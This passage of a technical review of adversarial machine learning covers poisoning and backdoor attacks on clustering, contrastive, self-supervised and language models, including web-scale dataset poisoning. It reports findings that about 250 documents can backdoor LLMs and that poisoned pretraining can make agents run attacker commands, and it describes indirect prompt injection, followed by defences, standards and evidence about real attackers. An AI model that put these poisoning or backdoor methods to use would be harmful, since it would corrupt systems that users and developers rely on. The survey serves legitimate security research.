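The first sum keeps each representative near its point, and the second pulls each pair of representatives together with weight *w*ᵢⱼ. Points whose representatives coincide form a cluster. The problem has exactly one solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. Attacking it is a two-level problem like poisoning a classifier, with clustering in place of training.

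Zheng and Li derive conditions on the altered data under which the clusters stay the same. With all weights equal to 1 and γ = 1.1, the points at 0, 2, 5 and 7 form two clusters, {0, 2} and {5, 7}. The second pair pulls equally on the points at 0 and 2, so these share a representative as long as they are no more than 2γ = 2.2 apart. An attacker can move the point at 2 to 2.2 without changing the clusters, but moving it to 2.3 splits the pair. In their experiments, too, moderate changes left the clusters intact and larger ones increased the damage in steps.

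This is the kind of mathematical limit that Biggio and colleagues called for in 2013, but it covers only changes to existing points and not attacks that add points, such as bridge attacks.

### Defences

There are few defences for clustering. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) systematically reviewed 86 papers on attacks and defences for models trained without labels. Only 10 dealt with clustering, compared with 42 on generative adversarial networks, which produce synthetic data, and 25 on autoencoders. The true number of clustering papers is probably higher, because the review's search query found only 46% of the relevant papers Mohus and Li had listed beforehand, although following citations later added more.

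Several of the ten papers described an attack and offered no defence. The others proposed a handful of measures:

- Game theory, in which the defender plans for the attacker's best response. Mohus and Li class this work as mainly theoretical.
- Adversarial training on examples of a particular attack. It made clustering more resistant to that attack, but the papers disagree about whether it lowers ordinary accuracy.
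- Yes-or-no values for the most important features, intended to stop an attacker from merging clusters. The Malheur experiment suggests that this is not enough, since all its features were of this kind and the clusters still merged.
- Privacy constraints, which protect the people in the data and not the clustering itself.

According to Chhabra and colleagues, Crussell and Kegelmeyer also proposed a defence for DBSCAN. After their attack stalled on the newer malware, Biggio and colleagues suggested limiting the features an attacker can manipulate.

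Work published after Mohus and Li finished collecting papers in August 2022 includes the conditions for convex clustering and a repair method that Zhou and colleagues tested against their own backdoor. The method retrains the poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using clean images that amount to about 10% of the data. On ImageNet-10, this raised accuracy with the trigger from 73.3% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a model that was never poisoned. But the defender has to check the images by hand and already have a clean clustering model, which they could often use instead of the repaired one.

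Zhou and colleagues ran this test only against the original attack. An attacker who expected the repair could look for a trigger that survives it. Mohus and Li describe no test of a clustering defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such attackers at least partly defeated most of the classifier defences tested against them, so success against an unchanged attack is weak evidence that a clustering defence will withstand an attacker who knows about it.

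## Poisoning unlabelled data in representation learning and pre-training

Developers often build encoders with contrastive training, the method that Zhou and colleagues attacked in clustering models. An encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. A developer can then train a small classifier on the representations with few labels. Large language models also learn from unlabelled data, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

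Unlabelled data is popular because labels are expensive. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, cite an estimate that labelling ImageNet cost several million dollars. The web has far more captioned images, and the captions describe many things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Larger language models need more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

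Unlabelled data collected from the web is too large to check by hand, and paying people to check it would cancel the money saved by not labelling it. An attacker may only need to publish something where an automated collector will find it, whereas poisoning a curated, labelled dataset requires getting samples past the people who label it.

### A chain of images that carries a false label

In semi-supervised learning, a few images have labels and many do not. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and when a prediction's probability is high enough (at least 95% in one method), the model trains on it as if a person had supplied the label. Labels thus spread from the labelled images to similar unlabelled ones.

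Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this to attach a wrong label to a chosen image *x*\* without labelling anything. The attacker picks an image *x*′ that already has the desired label and adds a series of unlabelled blends

*x*α = (1 − α)*x*′ + α*x*\*

with α running from 0 to 1. Suppose *x*′ is a labelled bird and *x*\* is a truck. The first blend looks almost exactly like the bird, so the model labels it "bird" and trains on it. That makes the model label the next blend "bird" too, and so on until it reaches the truck. The chain fills a gap with intermediate points, like the bridges between clusters, but it changes the label of one image instead of merging two groups. In one run, the model had learned the label of *x*′ after ten passes through the data, and the false label reached the target at about the eightieth.

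Carlini attacked three leading methods on CIFAR-10 (50,000 images, 40 of them labelled), a set of about 600,000 pictures of house numbers, and STL-10 (1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images). Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images for CIFAR-10, succeeded in 67% of attempts, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. Carlini made only eight attempts for each combination of method, dataset and poisoning rate. When too few blends were near the target, the false label usually spread only about nine tenths of the way to it.

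The attacker had to know one labelled image. Without that knowledge, an attacker who poisoned 1% of the data still made the model mislabel the target every time, but got the desired label only about half the time.

The more accurate methods were easier to poison. The attack rarely worked on older methods, which classified about 60% of images correctly, and it worked less often on the newer methods when Carlini deliberately undertrained them. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the poison. More labels sometimes helped the defender. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's successes against one method from five in eight attempts to one in eight, but the attack succeeded against the most vulnerable method in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels.

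Carlini also found a defence. The guessed label of an ordinary image depends on many other images, while that of an image in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours. Carlini therefore recorded how each prediction changed between training passes and looked for images whose changes closely followed those of a few others. This separated the poison from the clean images perfectly when the attack had worked, but it requires training the model twice. Carlini did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and expects future attacks to defeat it.

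### False captions

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from images and their captions. They have an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*. Training raises the similarity between *f*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) when *b* is the caption of image *a*, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The trained model can classify an image without any labelled examples by comparing the image's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification.

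An attacker can make such a model mistake a particular photograph for a basketball by adding copies of the photograph to the training data with captions about basketball. Training can fit these pairs either by moving the image's representation towards basketball or by moving the captions' representations towards the image, and only the first helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to favour the first, since training can more easily move the representation of one image than those of many different sentences.

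Poisoning three examples in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.0001%, made the model give the target image the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials. In a dataset of 15 million, poisoning 15 examples worked 20% of the time. For a backdoor, the attacker put the same patch, covering less than 1% of each image, on 300 different images among 3 million, or 0.01%, and gave them all captions about one concept. The backdoor worked 50% of the time.

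### A trigger that marks one category

Self-supervised learning on images alone uses no captions either. Many methods train the encoder to match two randomly altered versions of each image, as the contrastive clustering models did. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch on about 650 images, half of those in a single category such as Rottweilers. The patched images made up 0.5% of a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

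As in the clustering attack, the patch is easy for the encoder to detect. It appears only with Rottweilers, so its representation ends up near theirs. A developer later trains a linear classifier on this encoder, using clean, labelled images. The classifier learns which representations correspond to the label "Rottweiler", and so gives that label to other pictures with the patch.

Saha and colleagues tested ten combinations of category and patch. They put the patch on all 4,950 test images from other categories, and the table shows the average number that the classifier assigned to the attacker's category.

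| Training method | Training task | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match two versions of an image | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Match two versions of an image | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match an image with versions of itself and its neighbours | 13 | 830 |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 13 | 82 |
| Jigsaw | Put pieces of an image in order | 47 | 58 |
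| RotNet | Tell how far an image has been rotated | 49 | 63 |

The three methods that match images lost no accuracy on images without the patch. The counts behind the averages varied widely between categories, from 289 to 3,682 for BYOL. Jigsaw and RotNet resisted the attack, but classifiers built on them were right only about 20% of the time, which is too low for most developers to choose them for their security.

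The attack evidently depends on the patch appearing in both versions. When Saha and colleagues showed it in only one, the count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. This result counts against the explanation that the attack works because the patch sometimes appears in only one version, so that the encoder learns to match the patch with the dog.

This requirement also limits the choice of trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that imperceptible triggers designed for supervised learning worked less well in self-supervised learning, because they resembled the random changes that training makes to each image, which an encoder learns to ignore. Zhang and colleagues then designed invisible triggers that differed from these changes, and these were effective.

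Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect when they poisoned only 0.05% of the data, or about 65 images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) notes that earlier attacks of this kind were mostly less effective than attacks on supervised learning, and raises the question of whether self-supervised learning might be inherently resistant. Attacks seem to be much easier when the data includes captions, because the attacker can name the wrong concept directly.

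### Measuring damage when the model has no classes

One way to measure an attack on an encoder is by how far it moves representations, since an encoder doesn't classify anything and so has no error rate. Carlini and Terzis found that in a backdoored model, pairs of images that both carried the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs, a difference of five standard deviations. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) likewise describes these attacks as targeting the geometry of the representations by sending inputs with a trigger to a region the attacker controls.

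This measure needs no labels, and it takes less compute to estimate because it varies less from one trained model to the next. It also predicts errors, since images with more similar representations are more likely to get the same label.

The other way is to train a classifier on the representations and count its errors, as Saha and colleagues did. This requires labels again, and the result depends partly on the classifier. When they trained theirs with ten times as many labels, the average number of misclassified images rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2, from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL and from 830 to 1,491 for MSF. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail against a linear classifier built on the same encoder. A tester therefore has to include the later task in the attack model and state what the attacker knows about it. In both studies, the attacker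 had no control over the later classifier or its training data.

Evasion attacks on encoders can be described in the same terms. The attacker looks for a small change δ that moves the representation as far as possible:

maximise ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

To make *x* resemble a particular image *t*, the attacker instead minimises ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*t*)‖. Shafahi and colleagues used this feature collision to poison training data, but here it is applied to an input of a trained model. The attacker can solve both problems by following the encoder's gradient, without labels or knowledge of the later task. A single altered image could fool many classifiers that share the encoder.

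But moving a representation doesn't always cause an error. If a later classifier computes the score *w*·*f*(*x*) + *b*, a displacement *d* changes the score by *w*·*d*. Suppose the representation is (3, 1) and the classifier checks only whether the first feature is positive. Moving the representation by 5 along the second feature doesn't change the label, but moving it by −4 along the first does. The score can't change by more than ‖*w*‖‖*d*‖, so a proven limit on the displacement would protect every later linear classifier whose scores are far enough from the threshold.

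### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether this is realistic. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, so anyone who buys one of those domains can choose what later users download from it.

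Carlini and colleagues estimated that spending $60 a year on web domains would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads of ten datasets that they could have poisoned.

A buyer can replace the images but not the captions, so the attacker has to choose addresses whose captions already mention the target concept. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and changed the model's label for a chosen image in 60% of cases. They searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

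Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many include periodic copies of Wikipedia, and an edit made just before a copy is made stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Copying articles in random order, or waiting for moderators to act, would make this attack harder. Publishers of image datasets can supply a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that users can reject altered ones. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check, although it also rejects images that a site has merely resized.

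Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comments on web pages as a way to poison pre-training data. They took pages from a large web archive and replaced existing comments with their own text, without posting anything online. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates suggests that planted comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training collection they examined. The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated posts. The archive does not store the text of advertisements, so advertisements did not get through.

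### A near-constant number of documents

Before 2025, studies of poisoned pre-training usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data.

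Souly and colleagues planted a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every size of model.

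The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number needed to make up 0.1% of the training data, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
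| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. Stating the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data makes the largest model appear to need 22 times as much poison as the smallest. A larger training set also gives an attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

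Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Carlini and Terzis had earlier seen signs of this in image models, where 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. But 75 poisoned images became less effective once the dataset exceeded a million, so the required number may not be strictly constant.

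The way the spam filter SpamBayes scores words suggests why clean data offers so little protection. A word that occurs only in the attacker's messages has a raw score of 1, however much other mail there is. The number of messages that contain the word matters only because the filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value. Similarly, if a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, the training data contains no clean examples of it to counteract the poisoned ones.

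Souly and colleagues studied ordinary training without a defence, so extra data could still help when there is one. The lethal dose conjecture, described earlier, implies that the best possible defence could tolerate more poison as the training set grows.

### Count against percentage in later studies

Several results from 2026 support measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when 750 made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data still mattered, because with too little of it the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which made the attack easy to notice.

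Graf and colleagues report the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, but their results also fit this pattern. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the pre-trained model preferred it. Larger models had proportionally more training data, so the same percentage meant more poison. Poisoning 0.1% of the smallest model's data, or about 2.6 million tokens, raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points. For a model 20 times as large, poisoning 0.01%, or about 5.2 million tokens, raised it by 18.7 points, so a tenth of the share but about twice as many tokens had nearly the same effect.

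The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made a software agent run an attacker's command. In their largest model, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005% lowered the attack's success rate from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. The smaller share was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. The results at low poisoning rates come from single training runs, but they suggest that 250 documents may not be enough for complex behaviour.

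Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues' backdoor did survive it. With a different trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, their success rate rose from 13% in a model with 600 million parameters to 93% in one with 4 billion. All their models were trained on the same amount of data, so this result does not show whether success depends on the number or the percentage of poisoned examples.

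Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. After training on clean instructions, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%, possibly because the poison had no trigger. Clean conversations may correct a general preference, but they have little effect on a response to a phrase they never contain. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent trend in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked at four sizes up to 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

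Percentages are still suitable for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, poisoned a much larger share of the data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. In such an attack, the poison competes with clean data over the same predictions, so their proportions matter, as they did for the anomaly detector that averages its traffic. A security evaluation curve for a backdoor should instead have the number of poisoned examples on its horizontal axis, with the size of the dataset stated beside it.

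### Defences

Saha and colleagues removed their backdoor by distillation, in which a new encoder is trained to imitate the poisoned one on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the new encoder has no opportunity to learn the response to it. In a stronger version of the attack, with 1% of the data poisoned, distillation reduced the number of misclassified images from 1,683 to 38. This required clean images equal to a quarter of the dataset, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5%, accuracy fell to 32.1%.

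*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack, tested mainly on supervised image classifiers, that survives distillation. The attacker relabels ordinary images that share some natural property, rather than adding a patch. Clean images can have this property too, so the distilled model learns the false association from them. Artificial triggers lost almost all their effect in the same test.

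Monitoring training, which worked against Carlini's chain of images, may be less useful against contrastive backdoors. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a contrastive model learns the trigger and the normal content of a poisoned image together, and its loss falls about as fast on poisoned images as on clean ones. A defender who looks for images that the model learns unusually quickly would therefore miss the poisoned ones.

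For language models, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison was mixed into the data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes that defenders add their own poisoned examples when they train a model to follow instructions. When these made up 1% of the data, the attacks' success rates fell to nearly zero.

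Graf and colleagues suggest separating a page's comments from its main text and filtering the comments more strictly. They also tested having a language model rewrite web documents before training. Rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. Since filters will miss some poison, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger was.

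## Standards, law and evidence about real attackers

Terms that researchers developed for spam filters now appear in government guidance and European law. Critics object that many of the attacks these terms describe barely resemble what real attackers do.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST published voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI systems in January 2024 and a revised edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's page for the document still listed that edition, with a corrected file from April 2025 and a note about an error to fix in a later revision.

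The NIST document sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of this follows the academic attack model, but NIST turns capability into a list of things the attacker controls. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, it lists six: training data, test data, the model's parameters, source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit". The last is a restriction, because the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples. Each attack requires certain capabilities. A backdoor, for example, requires control of the training data to plant it and of the test data to insert the trigger.

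Generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, have a separate taxonomy.

| | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of learning | Training, then deployment | Pre-training and fine-tuning, then deployment |
| Attacker's goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, plus misuse |
| Attacker's capabilities | The six listed above | Control of training data, the model or outside resources; queries |
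| Main attacks | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks | Poisoning, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

Misuse means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The classifiers discussed earlier, such as spam filters, don't have this weakness because they don't follow instructions in their input.

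NIST also changed some of the older definitions. It defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants. This definition doesn't require a malicious class, so it also covers a clustering attack that hides samples in another group. NIST no longer treats specificity as a separate axis. It describes availability poisoning as typically indiscriminate and treats targeted poisoning as an integrity violation, so the focused attack on SpamBayes, which aimed to block one legitimate message, doesn't clearly fit either category.

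NIST gives little separate treatment to learning without labels. It notes that data poisoning can affect every kind of learning, but its index of attacks has no entries for clustering or anomaly detection. It files the published attacks under headings made for classifiers, and not all of them fit. It lists the poisoning of a malware clustering system under availability, which is right for an attack meant to disrupt the whole grouping. It also lists the attack that shifts an anomaly detector's mean there, but Kloft and Laskov's attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious point and otherwise work normally, which is an integrity violation under both the old definition and NIST's own. NIST discusses self-supervised learning mainly in the half of its report on generative AI, as the way developers pre-train large models.

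NIST points out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in parts of cryptography, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. It considers three approaches resilient to evasion so far: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network's output cannot change within a given region. The first two reduce accuracy, and formal verification does not scale well to large networks.

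NIST cites a theoretical result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Another result shows that a defender cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption about the attack. NIST also complains that papers on defences often cannot be compared because they use different assumptions and methods. It recommends that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, and report robustness alongside accuracy and other properties the defence may have made worse.

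### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, to resist these attacks. Spam filters are not classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

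Article 15 requires measures against attacks to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but does not state how strong an attack a system must withstand. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. A security evaluation curve could provide such a measurement, but someone would still have to decide which point on the curve is good enough.

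*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns ordinary shifts in the data. Article 15 of the Act similarly covers resilience to errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in the next. The paragraph on errors also requires systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A spammer who poisons a filter through its retraining exploits a related weakness, but the Act covers such poisoning in the paragraph on attacks.

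Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, legislators postponed them mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

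Most systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products in general, and the regulation confirms that a high-risk system that meets that act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

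### ATLAS and the recorded attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public knowledge base of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), from which NIST takes several of its examples. In the evasion cases, researchers defeated a neural network that detects malware communications, a detector of the domain names that botnets generate, and a commercial malware detector. Other researchers trained a surrogate of an email protection service and used what they learned to attack the real service. NIST notes that these attacks were demonstrations and did not lead to attacks in the wild. ATLAS also records a poisoning incident in which somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to a malware-sharing service, causing that family to be misclassified. Biggio and colleagues had assumed this kind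 of access when they poisoned malware clusters.

NIST describes other cases that involved real offenders. In the second half of 2020, a US identity-verification company counted more than 80,000 attempts to claim unemployment benefits by fooling its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get forged driving licences past the same company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious mail through. Huang and colleagues had thought this kind of integrity attack unrealistic against SpamBayes, but spammers evidently considered it worth trying against a much larger service.

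The number of incidents depends on what counts as an attack. NIST's first example of real-world poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist messages within a day. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) call the same case non-adversarial from a machine-learning perspective, because ordinary people caused it without using an algorithm. Under the attack model it is clearly poisoning, since the users deliberately supplied the data from which the system learned, and the model does not require an attacker to use an algorithm.

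### What attackers do to phishing detectors

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that few real threats involve tiny changes to images. For instance, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and gains little by keeping the change invisible.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence about real attackers beyond images. Hyrum Anderson later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, and co-author Fabio Pierazzi had led the attack on Android malware detectors described earlier. They began with a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides on the work, Apruzzese concluded that none of the incidents stemmed from adversarial examples.

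They then examined a commercial detector that classifies web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Many pages combined tactics, since the counts for all the tactics add up to 147. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

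This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but the sample was poorly suited to finding computed attacks because it contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. Biggio and colleagues designed their gradient attack to produce confident errors, so a successful attack of that kind would have passed the detector without reaching an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove how any of the 100 pages had been made, because a computed change can look like a good guess.

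### Systems, not single models

Apruzzese and colleagues' other main criticism is that researchers attack a model, whereas a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first tries to detect automated activity, the second checks whether an account is fake or stolen, the third looks for unusual behaviour, and only the fourth examines the content of a post. The classifiers in most research papers would belong to the fourth layer. An attacker who sends thousands of test messages, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment, would probably be caught by the first. A blocked attacker usually doesn't learn which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post.

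Parts of a system other than the classifier can also help the attacker. In one published attack, the software that resizes images before classification changed what the picture showed, so the classifier labelled the resized picture correctly but the system gave the wrong answer for the original.

Few research papers studied such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only deep learning and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included an experiment on a real system.

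Even papers that limit the attacker's queries may measure the wrong kind of effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector.

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | No published account |
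| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The fourth-place attack used about 31 times as many queries as the winning one. But the winners relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and took more than a month, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. A criminal with unlimited queries might well prefer the fourth team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want attack models to include the time, skill and money an attack requires.

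### What companies defend against

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 companies in 11 industries. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and poisoning was their main worry. Raff and colleagues report that only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Two years later, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked more than a hundred practitioners about countermeasures, and the general attitude was "Why do so?" In other interviews from 2022, a third of developers felt insecure about such attacks.

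In 2025, many organisations still had no process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Cisco quotes a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% had one, although 66% expected AI to have the biggest effect on cybersecurity in the coming year.

These surveys measure awareness better than danger, because a company that never checks its models for attacks will have none to report. But some practitioners have thought about the problem and still give it low priority. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued in 2022 that the main effort in an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Many simpler attacks were already getting past Sophos's detectors.

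### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues put the economic argument into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

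*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is the saving from attacks that now fail, and the right side is the cost of the additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

The robust image classifiers discussed earlier lost 4 to 14 points of accuracy on average. If the loss is 5 points, attacks must make up 5.3% of all inputs before the robust model is the better choice. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, about one attack in 1,800 inputs is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model can be justified when attacks do far more damage than ordinary errors, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts. For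 most companies they recommend an accurate model and protection by other means, such as cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering with training data. Robust training can also require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which strengthens their case.

The formula's weakness is that it uses the same rate of attack, *p*, for both models. Attackers choose their targets, so once an attack on the ordinary model works, others are likely to copy it and *p* will rise. The formula treats *p* as fixed, which repeats the stationarity assumption. It also errs in the opposite direction, because robust models misclassify attacks much more often than ordinary inputs, as the RobustBench results show.

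### Worst cases and improving attackers

Researchers who assume an attacker with perfect knowledge reply that their results give an upper limit on the damage a weaker attacker could do, and that defenders should not rely on attackers staying unskilled. But designing only for the worst case can backfire, as the fake fingerprint experiments showed. Worst-case tests are therefore useful in addition to tests with easy, common tricks, but should not replace them.

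Attackers can also find weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by considering one who makes random changes and keeps the most damaging. This procedure is much like the paper's gradient attack, but without a gradient to guide which changes to try. A tester who uses gradients may thus find a flaw that a patient attacker would eventually find by trial and error.

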